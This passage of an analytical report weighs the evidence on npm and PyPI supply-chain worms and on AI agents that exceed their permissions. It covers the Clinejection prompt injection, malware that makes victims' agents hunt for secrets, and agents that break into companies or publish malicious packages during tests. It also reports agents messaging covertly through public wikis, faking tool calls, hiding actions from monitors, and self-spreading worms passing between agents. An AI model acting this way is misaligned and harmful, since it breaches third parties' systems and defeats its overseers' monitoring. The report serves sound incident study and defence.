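Trent counts an October compromise at Tensorlake, which makes infrastructure for AI applications, as part of the same family. Defenders reportedly detected it in about 11 minutes. That is much shorter than the four hours that the Nx packages stayed on npm, but defenders still have to respond after detecting an attack. Miasma had published more than 20 versions from one account in less than three seconds. No detector can prevent releases at that speed, so the damage depends on how many people install them before npm takes them down.

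### What package and version counts measure

Endor Labs (2026), a software security company, had verified 384 ChainDrop packages and 1,136 malicious versions by late morning in California on 4 August, and called those numbers a minimum. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* cites Aikido's count of at least 868 packages and over 1,380 versions. OpenNET gives 444 packages and 2,212 versions. That is about half as many packages as Aikido's count but far more versions, so the companies must have used different counting methods, not just counted at different times.

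StepSecurity's count of 2,212 versions is high partly because ChainDrop republished many old versions of the packages it infected, according to SecurityWeek. The danger a package poses doesn't rise in proportion to its number of malicious versions.

Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) says the May worm spread to over 400 packages, whereas SafeDep counted about 170 packages and 404 versions. The higher package count may well be the number of versions, reported as packages by mistake.

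Even an accurate package count is a poor measure of how far a worm has spread. The 314 packages in the wave of 19 May all belonged to one account, so an attacker could have infected them all with a single stolen credential. Shai-Hulud's first wave infected fewer packages by SecurityWeek's count, but it involved more than 40 accounts, which is better evidence of spread from one victim to another.

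| Attack | Packages | Malicious versions | What else researchers could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | 8 | 19 | More than 1,700 users with leaked secrets |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | 180 to 500 or more | More than 700 | More than 40 developer accounts taken over |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 19 May | 314 | 637 | One account taken over |
| ChainDrop | 444 | 2,212 | Malware running in 10 environments that Unit 42 could see |

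Nx had by far the fewest packages in the table but the most confirmed victims, so a ranking by package count would be misleading. The victim counts in the last column are not directly comparable, though, because Nx victims' secrets appeared in public, while Unit 42 mainly sees its own customers' machines.

Counts of repositories holding stolen data have the same problem. Unit 42 found 453 that matched ChainDrop's pattern, but they belonged to only five GitHub accounts.

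### Why weekly downloads overstate the number of victims

The largest figures come from adding up how often people normally download the affected packages, so they do not measure downloads of the malicious versions. For ChainDrop, Infosecurity Magazine's headline gave "two billion monthly installs", while Elastic Security Labs put the total at over 1.3 billion a month.

The Nx case shows how large the difference can be. The malicious versions were available for four hours, or 1/42 of a week. If Nx's six million weekly installations were spread evenly, about 143,000 would have taken place in that time. The 1,700 users Wiz identified as having leaked secrets equal about 1% of those installations and 0.03% of the weekly total.

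The 1,700 are a minimum because the malware uploaded secrets only when it could create a repository through GitHub's command-line tool on the victim's machine. Wiz thinks an unknown number of other people ran it without losing data this way. Even if the true total were ten times as high, most of the 143,000 installations would have caused no known infection.

There are several reasons for this:

- Many projects record the exact version of each package they use and keep installing that version until somebody changes it. CISA recommended this after Shai-Hulud, with versions from before the attack.
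- A poisoned version may not be the one a project accepts. The malicious keyv release was numbered 6.0.0, and npm's usual settings don't move a project from version 4 or 5 to version 6 automatically. (This protects less when a worm also republishes older versions.)
- A pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a week for a single team.
- Security companies download new releases to check them, as they did with the package that Mythos 5 published during a test.

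Adding the packages' download counts together makes the overstatement worse. OpenNET lists weekly downloads of 154 million for keyv, about 150 million for flat-cache and about 148 million for file-entry-cache. The numbers are close because these packages depend on one another, and one installation often fetches all three. The combined total of roughly 450 million counts many installations three times.

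Download figures are still useful for deciding which packages to protect first, because they show how many people a worm could reach if nobody noticed it for weeks. But one infected pipeline can matter more than thousands of harmless downloads. The later phases of the Nx attack exposed over 700 private repositories belonging to a single organisation.

### Four roles of AI agents in package malware

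Throughout the attacks since Nx, developers have kept AI agents on the same machines as their publishing tokens. Reports often say the malware targets AI agents or uses AI, descriptions that can mean very different things.

| Role of the agent | Seen in real attacks | Found in the code, or still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credentials | Keys for AI services leaked from Nx victims | |
| Place to persist | Miasma put configuration files into real projects | How many machines became infected through such files |
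| Tool the malware calls on | Nx used victims' agents, successfully in under a quarter of cases | SANDWORM_MODE's rewriting feature, which its authors had switched off |
| Installer of packages | No well-documented case in these attacks | How often agents installed poisoned versions |

Malware can use ordinary code to steal an agent's keys, much as it steals any other password, so the agent doesn't need to be running. GitGuardian found that OpenAI keys were among the most common secrets in the Nx leak, along with keys for GitHub, npm and Amazon's cloud. SANDWORM_MODE searched for keys to nine language model providers. A thief could use such keys to run models at the victim's expense.

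The second role is more worrying because it can bring the infection back after a developer removes the bad package. ChainDrop can use stolen GitHub credentials to add configuration files for Claude and VS Code to a victim's projects. Microsoft points out that this can also spread the infection to colleagues who download those projects. The published Miasma code contains payloads for 15 coding agents.

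SafeDep saw Miasma's files in real projects, so attackers have used this method. It is harder to know how often it worked, because starting malware on a private computer leaves no public record, unlike publishing a release on npm. The program around the model reads these settings and starts the malware by itself, so the model may never see the files, and training it to be more careful would make no difference.

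SANDWORM_MODE combined a package worm with prompt injection, which depends on the model following planted instructions. It added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each containing an instruction for the assistant to read the user's secret keys and save them where the malware could collect them. Socket and Endor Labs analyzed the malware's code, which shows what the assistant would be told to do but not whether any victim's assistant obeyed.

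### How well the Nx malware's AI search worked

Nx is the only attack in the family for which researchers measured what the victims' agents did. The malware looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on each machine and told any it found to search for files that might contain valuable data. The malware would then upload those files.

This failed more often than it worked. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had such a tool installed, compared with a third in GitGuardian's. Some tools had no credit or weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could read stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases the agent searched only the folder where Nx was installed, and produced the same 14 or 15 harmless files each time.

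The attackers changed their instructions at least twice during the attack. One version called the search an authorised security test, presumably to sound legitimate, but Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

Wiz found that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian reported a similar rate, with 95 of 366 targeted systems writing the intended list of files. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the about 20,000 files taken this way, while the first phase of the attack exposed more than 2,000 secrets in total. The malware's ordinary code had already taken the most useful secrets, the GitHub and npm tokens.

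GitGuardian suggests that refusals may be an unintended but valuable security control. Refusals did help, but the figures also include many failures that were not refusals, which a better-prepared attacker could avoid. The figures also reflect the models of August 2025. A current agent would probably be much better at finding secrets if it did not refuse to look for them.

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* discusses Nx and the altered Amazon Q plug-in, the first two recorded cases of malware that calls on its victims' agents. The Nx attack partly succeeded, but the Amazon Q attack failed completely because its planted instruction never ran.

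SANDWORM_MODE's code included a feature that was meant to use a model on the victim's own computer to rewrite the malware, changing names and structure so that scanners wouldn't detect the next copy. Socket and Endor Labs found the feature disabled in the samples they examined. It also required the victim to have a suitable model running already, which most people don't. The samples don't show whether the rewritten malware would still have worked.

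### Agents as installers

Coding agents install packages frequently, so some have very likely installed a poisoned one. An agent that accepts the newest version without checking how recently it was released could easily install a worm and help it spread, especially if the agent runs in a pipeline that can publish packages.

However, the clearest case of software installing a poisoned package without being asked did not involve AI. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team discovered that its own VS Code plug-in had been installing the malicious versions automatically. The team released a version without that function about five hours later.

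An agent's installation looks almost the same as a person's in a registry's records. An investigator would need logs from the victim's machine to tell them apart, and victims rarely publish those. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that agents seldom install poisoned packages. The SANDWORM_MODE package names that resembled Claude Code and OpenClaw don't show whether agents installed them, because people looking for those tools could also have mistyped the names.

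### Did any of these worms need a language model to spread?

Shai-Hulud and its successors use ordinary code, rather than AI agents, to find credentials, copy themselves into packages and publish the results. The Nx attack is the only one shown to have made its victims' agents carry out tasks for it, and it did not spread by itself.

Using an AI model would probably have slowed the worms down. They look up the packages an account can publish and change each one in the same way, a repetitive job that a short program does well. Miasma updated more than 20 package versions in less than three seconds, about as long as an agent might take for a single step.

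Better-behaved models would therefore have done almost nothing to stop the spread. Blocking install scripts, using credentials that expire quickly and having a person approve each release all hinder it, whether or not an agent is involved. The attacks on TanStack and keyv suggest that human approval deserves more weight than it has had, since both got past defences that assumed the pipeline could be trusted.

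A model could be more useful for making each copy of a worm different, which is where the worms have so far been weak. npm can block uploads that resemble known malware, and researchers can link hundreds of infected packages because they contain the same code. Varied copies would make both jobs harder. Whoever wrote SANDWORM_MODE evidently had this in mind, although ordinary code would still have done the copying and publishing.

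## How complete the public record is

Any researcher can download and study a malicious package in a public registry. When an agent exceeds its permissions, however, the evidence is usually in a private log, and the public hears about it only if somebody reads the log and decides to publish. The known cases therefore over-represent malware in public registries and tests at the few organisations that have searched their own records.

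### Who noticed first

Outside researchers and security companies found most of the malicious extensions and self-spreading packages. The cases of agents exceeding their permissions became known in more varied ways.

| Case | Who noticed something first | When the organisation running the agent knew |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | PocketOS itself | Within a day |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its security alerts | 20 July, a week after the attack ended |
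| Mythos 5's malicious package | PyPI's systems and an outside researcher | 24 July, from a search of old transcripts |
| Early Opus 4.6's break-in, January | Anthropic, as far as is known | August |
| AISI agent's malicious code | A student, who warned the project's maintainer | 28 July, from a general security alert |
| False murder tip | The police system, which marked it as spam | About two months later |
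| Messages on a German wiki | A moderator, who began deleting pages in June | Weeks before outsiders reported it in September |

In several of these cases, an outsider saw the effects but couldn't tell whose agent was responsible, or even that an agent was involved. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Often only the organisation running an agent has the transcripts that would show whether it was responsible. Other incidents may be recorded in abuse logs as ordinary spam or hacking.

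The wiki case nearly stayed out of the public record. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) recounts that the agents were doing some kind of web research test when they discovered that they could edit public wikis. They spent weeks using the wikis to exchange messages. They made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and created backups when the moderator started deleting pages.

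Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relies on Reuters, says that two researchers found the messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. About half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

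Investigators soon found more sites. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* draws on six sets of investigators, whose totals differed but were all above 10, with one counting 18. They mostly matched usernames and strings of text across sites, and Reuters could not verify every claim. Volunteers in the group Swarmchasers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most finds are a handful of posts and that nobody has linked most of the new sites to a company.

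Reuters considers this behaviour closer to spam than to hacking, so it adds little to the known harm and matters more as evidence about disclosure. OpenAI told Reuters that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That statement would still be true if OpenAI had identified many smaller or less severe incidents and not described them.

### Anthropic's transcript scans

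Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they included the January break-in.

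Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets the order wrong, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it started the larger search.

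The result is reassuring, but less than it might seem from the number of transcripts. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The reviewer was a Claude model, which could have made the same mistake as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation.

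The search also doesn't rule out milder incidents. Anthropic disclosed a number of those in October, including the false murder tip.

### Why the published rates can't be compared

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, or about 1 in 23,500, involved a break-in. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The two rates give almost no evidence of whose agents were more dangerous, even though AISI's is about 1,900 times as high.

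AISI gave every agent an open internet connection and a hard challenge, while Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude *could* have got online. Anthropic hasn't published how many of those runs had both a live connection and a target that the model couldn't reach. If there were only 1,000 such runs, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to somebody's real systems, whereas AISI included failed attempts and messages meant to deceive people. AISI's count would probably be much lower by Anthropic's standard.

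The runs were also not independent. In four of Anthropic's six, the agent attacked the same company in the same exercise, so one badly chosen company name accounts for most of the total. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. At AISI, later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

Including the January case, the larger search gives a rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. This rate is lower than the earlier one because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, and not because Claude became safer between July and September.

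Nobody has published how often everyday tasks end like PocketOS's when a coding agent has access to a live database, so any figure for the risk to an ordinary company would be a guess.

### What a clean search can rule out

The risk can be above zero even if no incidents have been found. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of a harmful event, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no events in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

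Five of the seven models that AISI tested did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs combined. If we treat those five as alike, the 95% upper bound on their rate of unsanctioned behavior is about 7% (3/44). GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs, or 2.9%, which is below that bound, so these results don't show that the five models were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every event. If only a share *s* of events would be noticed, the bound rises to about 3/(*ns*). After 10,000 runs with no observed event, the risk is probably below 0.03% if detection is perfect, but the bound is 0.3% if only one event in ten would be noticed.

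Real values of *s* are hard to find. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from its stronger agents was eligible for monitoring. If unmonitored traffic were the only gap, the lower figure would loosen the bound only from 3/*n* to 4/*n*. But monitoring can also miss misbehaviour in the traffic it covers, and METR also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If agents that misbehave are more likely to hide their actions, *s* could be far below 75%.

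METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It did not say how many runs it had scanned, so the result can't be used to set an upper limit on how often this happens.

### How the sources distort the record

Laboratories have the best evidence, but they also have the most to lose by publishing it. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a laboratory that never searches will appear to have had no incidents. The Next Web mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, so the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

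Laboratories are most reliable when they report facts that make them look bad, as when Anthropic admitted that its July explanation was too favorable to its models. Their assurances about safeguards deserve more doubt because outsiders usually can't check them.

Security companies have an incentive to publish alarming reports, which help sell their products. But they usually name the packages and versions they find, so competitors can check their work. This makes their reports much more trustworthy on what malware does than on how many people it has harmed. They also tend to find the kinds of threats their products are built to detect.

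Incident databases have the same gaps as the news coverage they draw on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) covers the package that Mythos 5 published. It lists 16 reports, but two are Anthropic's own posts and most of the others are news stories about Anthropic's disclosures. The editors did not know when the incident had happened, so they dated it 30 July, the day of Anthropic's announcement, although the package had appeared on PyPI on 18 July. A chart of such entries by month would partly show when companies chose to announce incidents.

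Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database split Anthropic's July disclosure into three entries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki messages and the attack on Hugging Face in one AI-generated summary, even though OpenAI says the two were unrelated.

### What outside investigators were allowed to see

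Independent investigators could correct some of these biases, but so far the companies have largely set the terms of their work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, although the original plan was for two. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

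The investigators could not test how the research model behind most of the attack would have behaved in other circumstances, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had faked some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of them. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

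The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. They also admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could refuse access next time. This is a good reason to wonder what the report leaves out, but a weaker reason to doubt its contents, since much of the material is embarrassing to OpenAI and some of it contradicts the company's first account of the agents' motives.

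Publication terms have varied a lot between projects. For a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page private report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

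*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. METR was free to disclose those redactions.

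METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents is a different project (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic announced it on 9 September with an initial length of eight weeks, which Anthropic and METR can agree to extend. No findings appear to have been made public by early December. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own incident, and is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

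### METR's proposal and the duty to report

METR wants companies to log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower investigation, like the visit to OpenAI, could establish the basic facts sooner.

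A consistent log would also make it possible to estimate rates, if companies published how many runs they had searched and how. But METR's proposal depends on companies agreeing to it.

The law requires much less. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that does little damage may not qualify. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Most categories of incident also require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

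In September OpenAI asked Congress to go further and require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. That would cover an escape that harmed nobody, which neither existing definition clearly covers. However, as The Next Web points out, each of these duties begins only once a company knows what has happened. A company that never searched its transcripts could therefore have nothing to report and still comply fully.

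## How much of a full chained attack has been seen

No public report describes a full chained attack. One agent completed the first four of the six links during a test. Package worms regularly complete the fifth without an agent, but nobody has shown a single attack that does both.

### The evidence for each link

The last row of the table gives the best evidence grade for an agent, rather than a person or ordinary malware, completing the link.

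| Incident | 1. Crossing the boundary | 2. Gaining credentials | 3. Release | 4. Installation by others | 5. Onward spread | 6. Survival | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Everyday use |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | One package, for one target | Only OpenAI's package store | No | No | Test |
| Mythos 5's PyPI package | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 systems | No | No | Test |
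| AISI's tests | Yes | None known | Tried, but a maintainer refused | One user, in a container | No | No | Test |
| Cline release 2.3.0 | Probably | By the attacker | By the attacker | About 4,000 downloads | No | No | Everyday use |
| Package worms | No agent | By ordinary code | By ordinary code | Yes | Yes | For short periods | Everyday use |
| AgentWorm | Yes | Not tested | By the researchers | Yes | Up to five hops | Only projected | Laboratory |
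| Best grade for an agent | Everyday use | Everyday use | Test | Test | Laboratory | Argued only | |

Agents have completed the first two links in ordinary work, as in the PocketOS deletion.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) points out that anyone with an email address can release a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. Even so, Mythos 5 spent most of a long session getting an account. An agent in a release pipeline might find a working publishing token already there.

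The evidence for installation is weaker than "15 systems" suggests, because all 15 were probably security companies' scanners. Developers' own agents also install packages often. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing an npm package that was open to takeover, one of more than 1,500 exposed by a flaw in trusted publishing that GitHub fixed on 2 October. The package was vulnerable but not necessarily malicious, so this isn't a case of an agent installing malware.

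Package worms routinely spread to new victims, but agents have done so only in laboratories. Worms have also briefly spread faster than defenders could respond, by publishing hundreds of infected versions within minutes. The only support for this sixth link in an agent-led attack is a calculation.

### Which links have occurred together

Mythos 5 got furthest, completing the first four links of the chain in a single run. Anthropic notes that when the model uploaded its package, it had no information about the company whose credentials it would steal. Worms also reach their victims without targeting them specifically.

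However, Mythos 5 used the stolen credentials to get into more of the company's systems, not to publish anything. It was preparing a second package when time ran out, but that would have been another release by the same agent. To spread further, a copy would have had to reach a machine with a publishing token and contain code to use that token.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had much more access but released very little. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the request was closed and the branch deleted. The malicious package they used against OpenAI's own package store worked. According to OpenAI, the agents put it in a stranger's account on another company's storage platform and got the store to fetch it from there. But they had built it for that one target, and OpenAI found no harm to the storage platform beyond the misuse of the account.

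Knowledge spread between the agents, so one success quickly led to many, as it would with a worm. Some agents repeated the technique that had exposed Hugging Face's private files, and others reused a production credential from the message board. But OpenAI had started all of these agents, and the machines they took over at Hugging Face ran a small control script, not new agents. After OpenAI began stopping the runs, its responders took only hours to disable 311 repositories that had carried messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

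Package worms gain credentials, publish packages and spread within seconds, but they run on ordinary code that couldn't have planned the attack on Hugging Face.

A worm and agents exceeding their permissions both affected OpenAI in the same spring. According to SC Media, Mini Shai-Hulud compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material, so the company replaced its certificates. OpenAI's agents were already misusing its package store in May. Nothing connects the two events, but they show that one organisation can be exposed to both threats at the same time.

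### The Cline compromise of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a Claude agent to answer issues, the bug reports and questions that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

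The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed within days that a title could carry instructions. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes his test on a copy of the project, in which Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt.

The agent had no publishing token and could not change Cline's code. But it shared a file cache with the pipeline that published a trial version of Cline every night, and that pipeline had publishing tokens. An attacker who tampered with the cache could get code into the nightly run and steal the tokens, which also worked for ordinary releases.

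Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, got no useful reply and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. In Cline's own account, *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) admits that the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

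On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and forwarded the information to the company. Cline replied the next day that all the old tokens were invalid.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The official advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, says the only addition was an install script that put OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later.

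The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Nearly all of the eight-hour exposure therefore came after the first detection.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The harm was slight, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and, as Henrik Plate of Endor Labs pointed out, the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline's editor plug-ins were unaffected.

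Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that a more sophisticated attacker could have sent a backdoor to the millions of people who use Cline's VS Code plug-in. Snyk also quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia's warning that if an attacker can send prompts to an installed agent, the agent can do the work of malware. There are no reports of anyone doing this with the copies of OpenClaw that Cline installed.

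### Did a manipulated agent open the way?

Probably, although nobody has published a log that proves it.

The best evidence is in Bargury (2026), *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Bargury used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained a planted instruction for Cline's agent. It closely resembled Khan's test, which had been visible in a public repository. The account that posted the issue had a name imitating GitHub's automation, and about five minutes later it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

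Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly pipeline failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering. Two weeks later, an outsider had a working token.

The available accounts do not show what the agent did when it read the issue. Bargury could not recover the files that the instruction pointed to. Rizwan explains what an attacker *could* have done at each step, then discusses the stolen token without citing a run in which the agent followed the instruction. Khan called the agent "the most obvious path" but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had started there. The AI Incident Database describes the attacker only as having "reportedly" exploited the agent.

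I still think it is much more likely than not that the agent obeyed, because the instruction, the tampering and the theft fit together, and the same kind of instruction had worked every time in Khan's tests. The attempt to manipulate a working agent and the release both belong in the highest evidence grade, but the agent's obedience is an inference.

The date of the issue also affects who appears responsible. Snyk writes that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. If Bargury is right, the attacker had already attacked before the disclosure, and the later release was possible because Cline had deleted the wrong token. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan as saying that the tests never touched Cline's own repository.

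Even in the most likely account, the agent carried out only the first part of the attack. A person wrote the instruction, took the token and waited almost three weeks to use it. Bargury thinks the person was a bug hunter making a point, because the payload was harmless and the same account had probed a practice repository at another company the day before. The copies of OpenClaw did not publish anything, so the attack did not spread through them.

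Other projects shared Cline's weakness. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security researchers demonstrated similar attacks on three vendors' own agent repositories, according to Security Arsenal.

### Laboratory worms that spread between agents

In 2024, researchers built Morris II, a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another. Prompt Infection, a project from the same period, did the same with agents that message each other. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that these early versions did not persist from one session to the next.

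In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more durable worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a private network. They infected the first agent themselves and then left the agents to interact. A trial counted as a success only if the worm wrote itself into the next agent's permanent settings, ran a harmful task after a restart and passed itself on during a routine exchange. The worm did all three in 63% of 2,250 trials.

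The worm spread best when an infected agent recommended a malicious skill, which worked 82% of the time. Sending the instructions directly worked in 55% of trials, and sharing a web page in 51%. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 84% of the time against Minimax-M2.5. Some models refused at first but complied when the infected agent asked again. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three.

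In a separate experiment that allowed up to five hops, the skill route averaged 4.8 hops. Direct messages averaged 3.0, because each model reworded the instructions, which gradually became vaguer.

OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped the worm completely. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had the controls enabled that would stop the worm from spreading.

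*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, goes further in one respect, because its worm moved between different agent products without any human action, using files the agents keep between sessions.

These results show that agents can pass an infection on, but not how far it would spread outside a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In a real chat group, somebody might notice agents urging newcomers to change their settings. People designed the worm in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent that exceeds its permissions would create one itself.

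Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle of interaction, 37% to 58% of all the agents would remain infected, depending on the model. This assumes each agent meets five others per cycle. If each met only one, the outbreak would die out for every model in the study under the same formula. Nobody has measured the real number of contacts, so the projection is "argued only".

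### Invented package names

Other laboratory work concerns slopsquatting, one way a victim might be led to install a harmful package. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a package under one of those names and wait for someone to install it.

The standard baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. The large improvement since 2024 has therefore been among the worst models, with little change among the best.

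All five models invented 104 names in common. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of them.

Few attackers seem to be registering invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during that time, with no visible effect on registrations, but the study was so small that it could have detected only a large effect. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

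*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a much higher figure for coding models that run on a user's own computer, with 21.7% of package names flagged as invented. This matches the 2024 average for open models only by coincidence. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI but looked suspicious, so the share of names missing from PyPI was nearer 11%.

Churilov tested models without search tools. An agent that checks the registry first would notice a missing package, but the check wouldn't help once an attacker had registered the name. Mythos 5 did something similar to such an attacker when it registered a package name that was in its exercise's setup instructions but not in the registry.

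### What has no public example

Recent attacks on agent users still depend on people. *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described criminals who posed as investors and persuaded cryptocurrency developers to install npm packages disguised as AI tools. The packages stole data, and the criminals altered a real coding agent to route its requests through their servers.

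As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public example of:

- an agent releasing a harmful package or extension during ordinary work, outside a test
- a package released by an agent whose copies then released more copies
- a prompt or skill spreading by itself between real users' agents
- a package worm using a model to get past obstacles as it spread
- an agent-led attack that kept growing despite defenders' efforts

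A prompt that spread between agents would be easier to miss than a package worm, because it might leave traces only in private chats and logs. A package worm has to publish its copies openly, so researchers would probably find it, but they might not realise that an agent had started it.

### Is the gap small or large?

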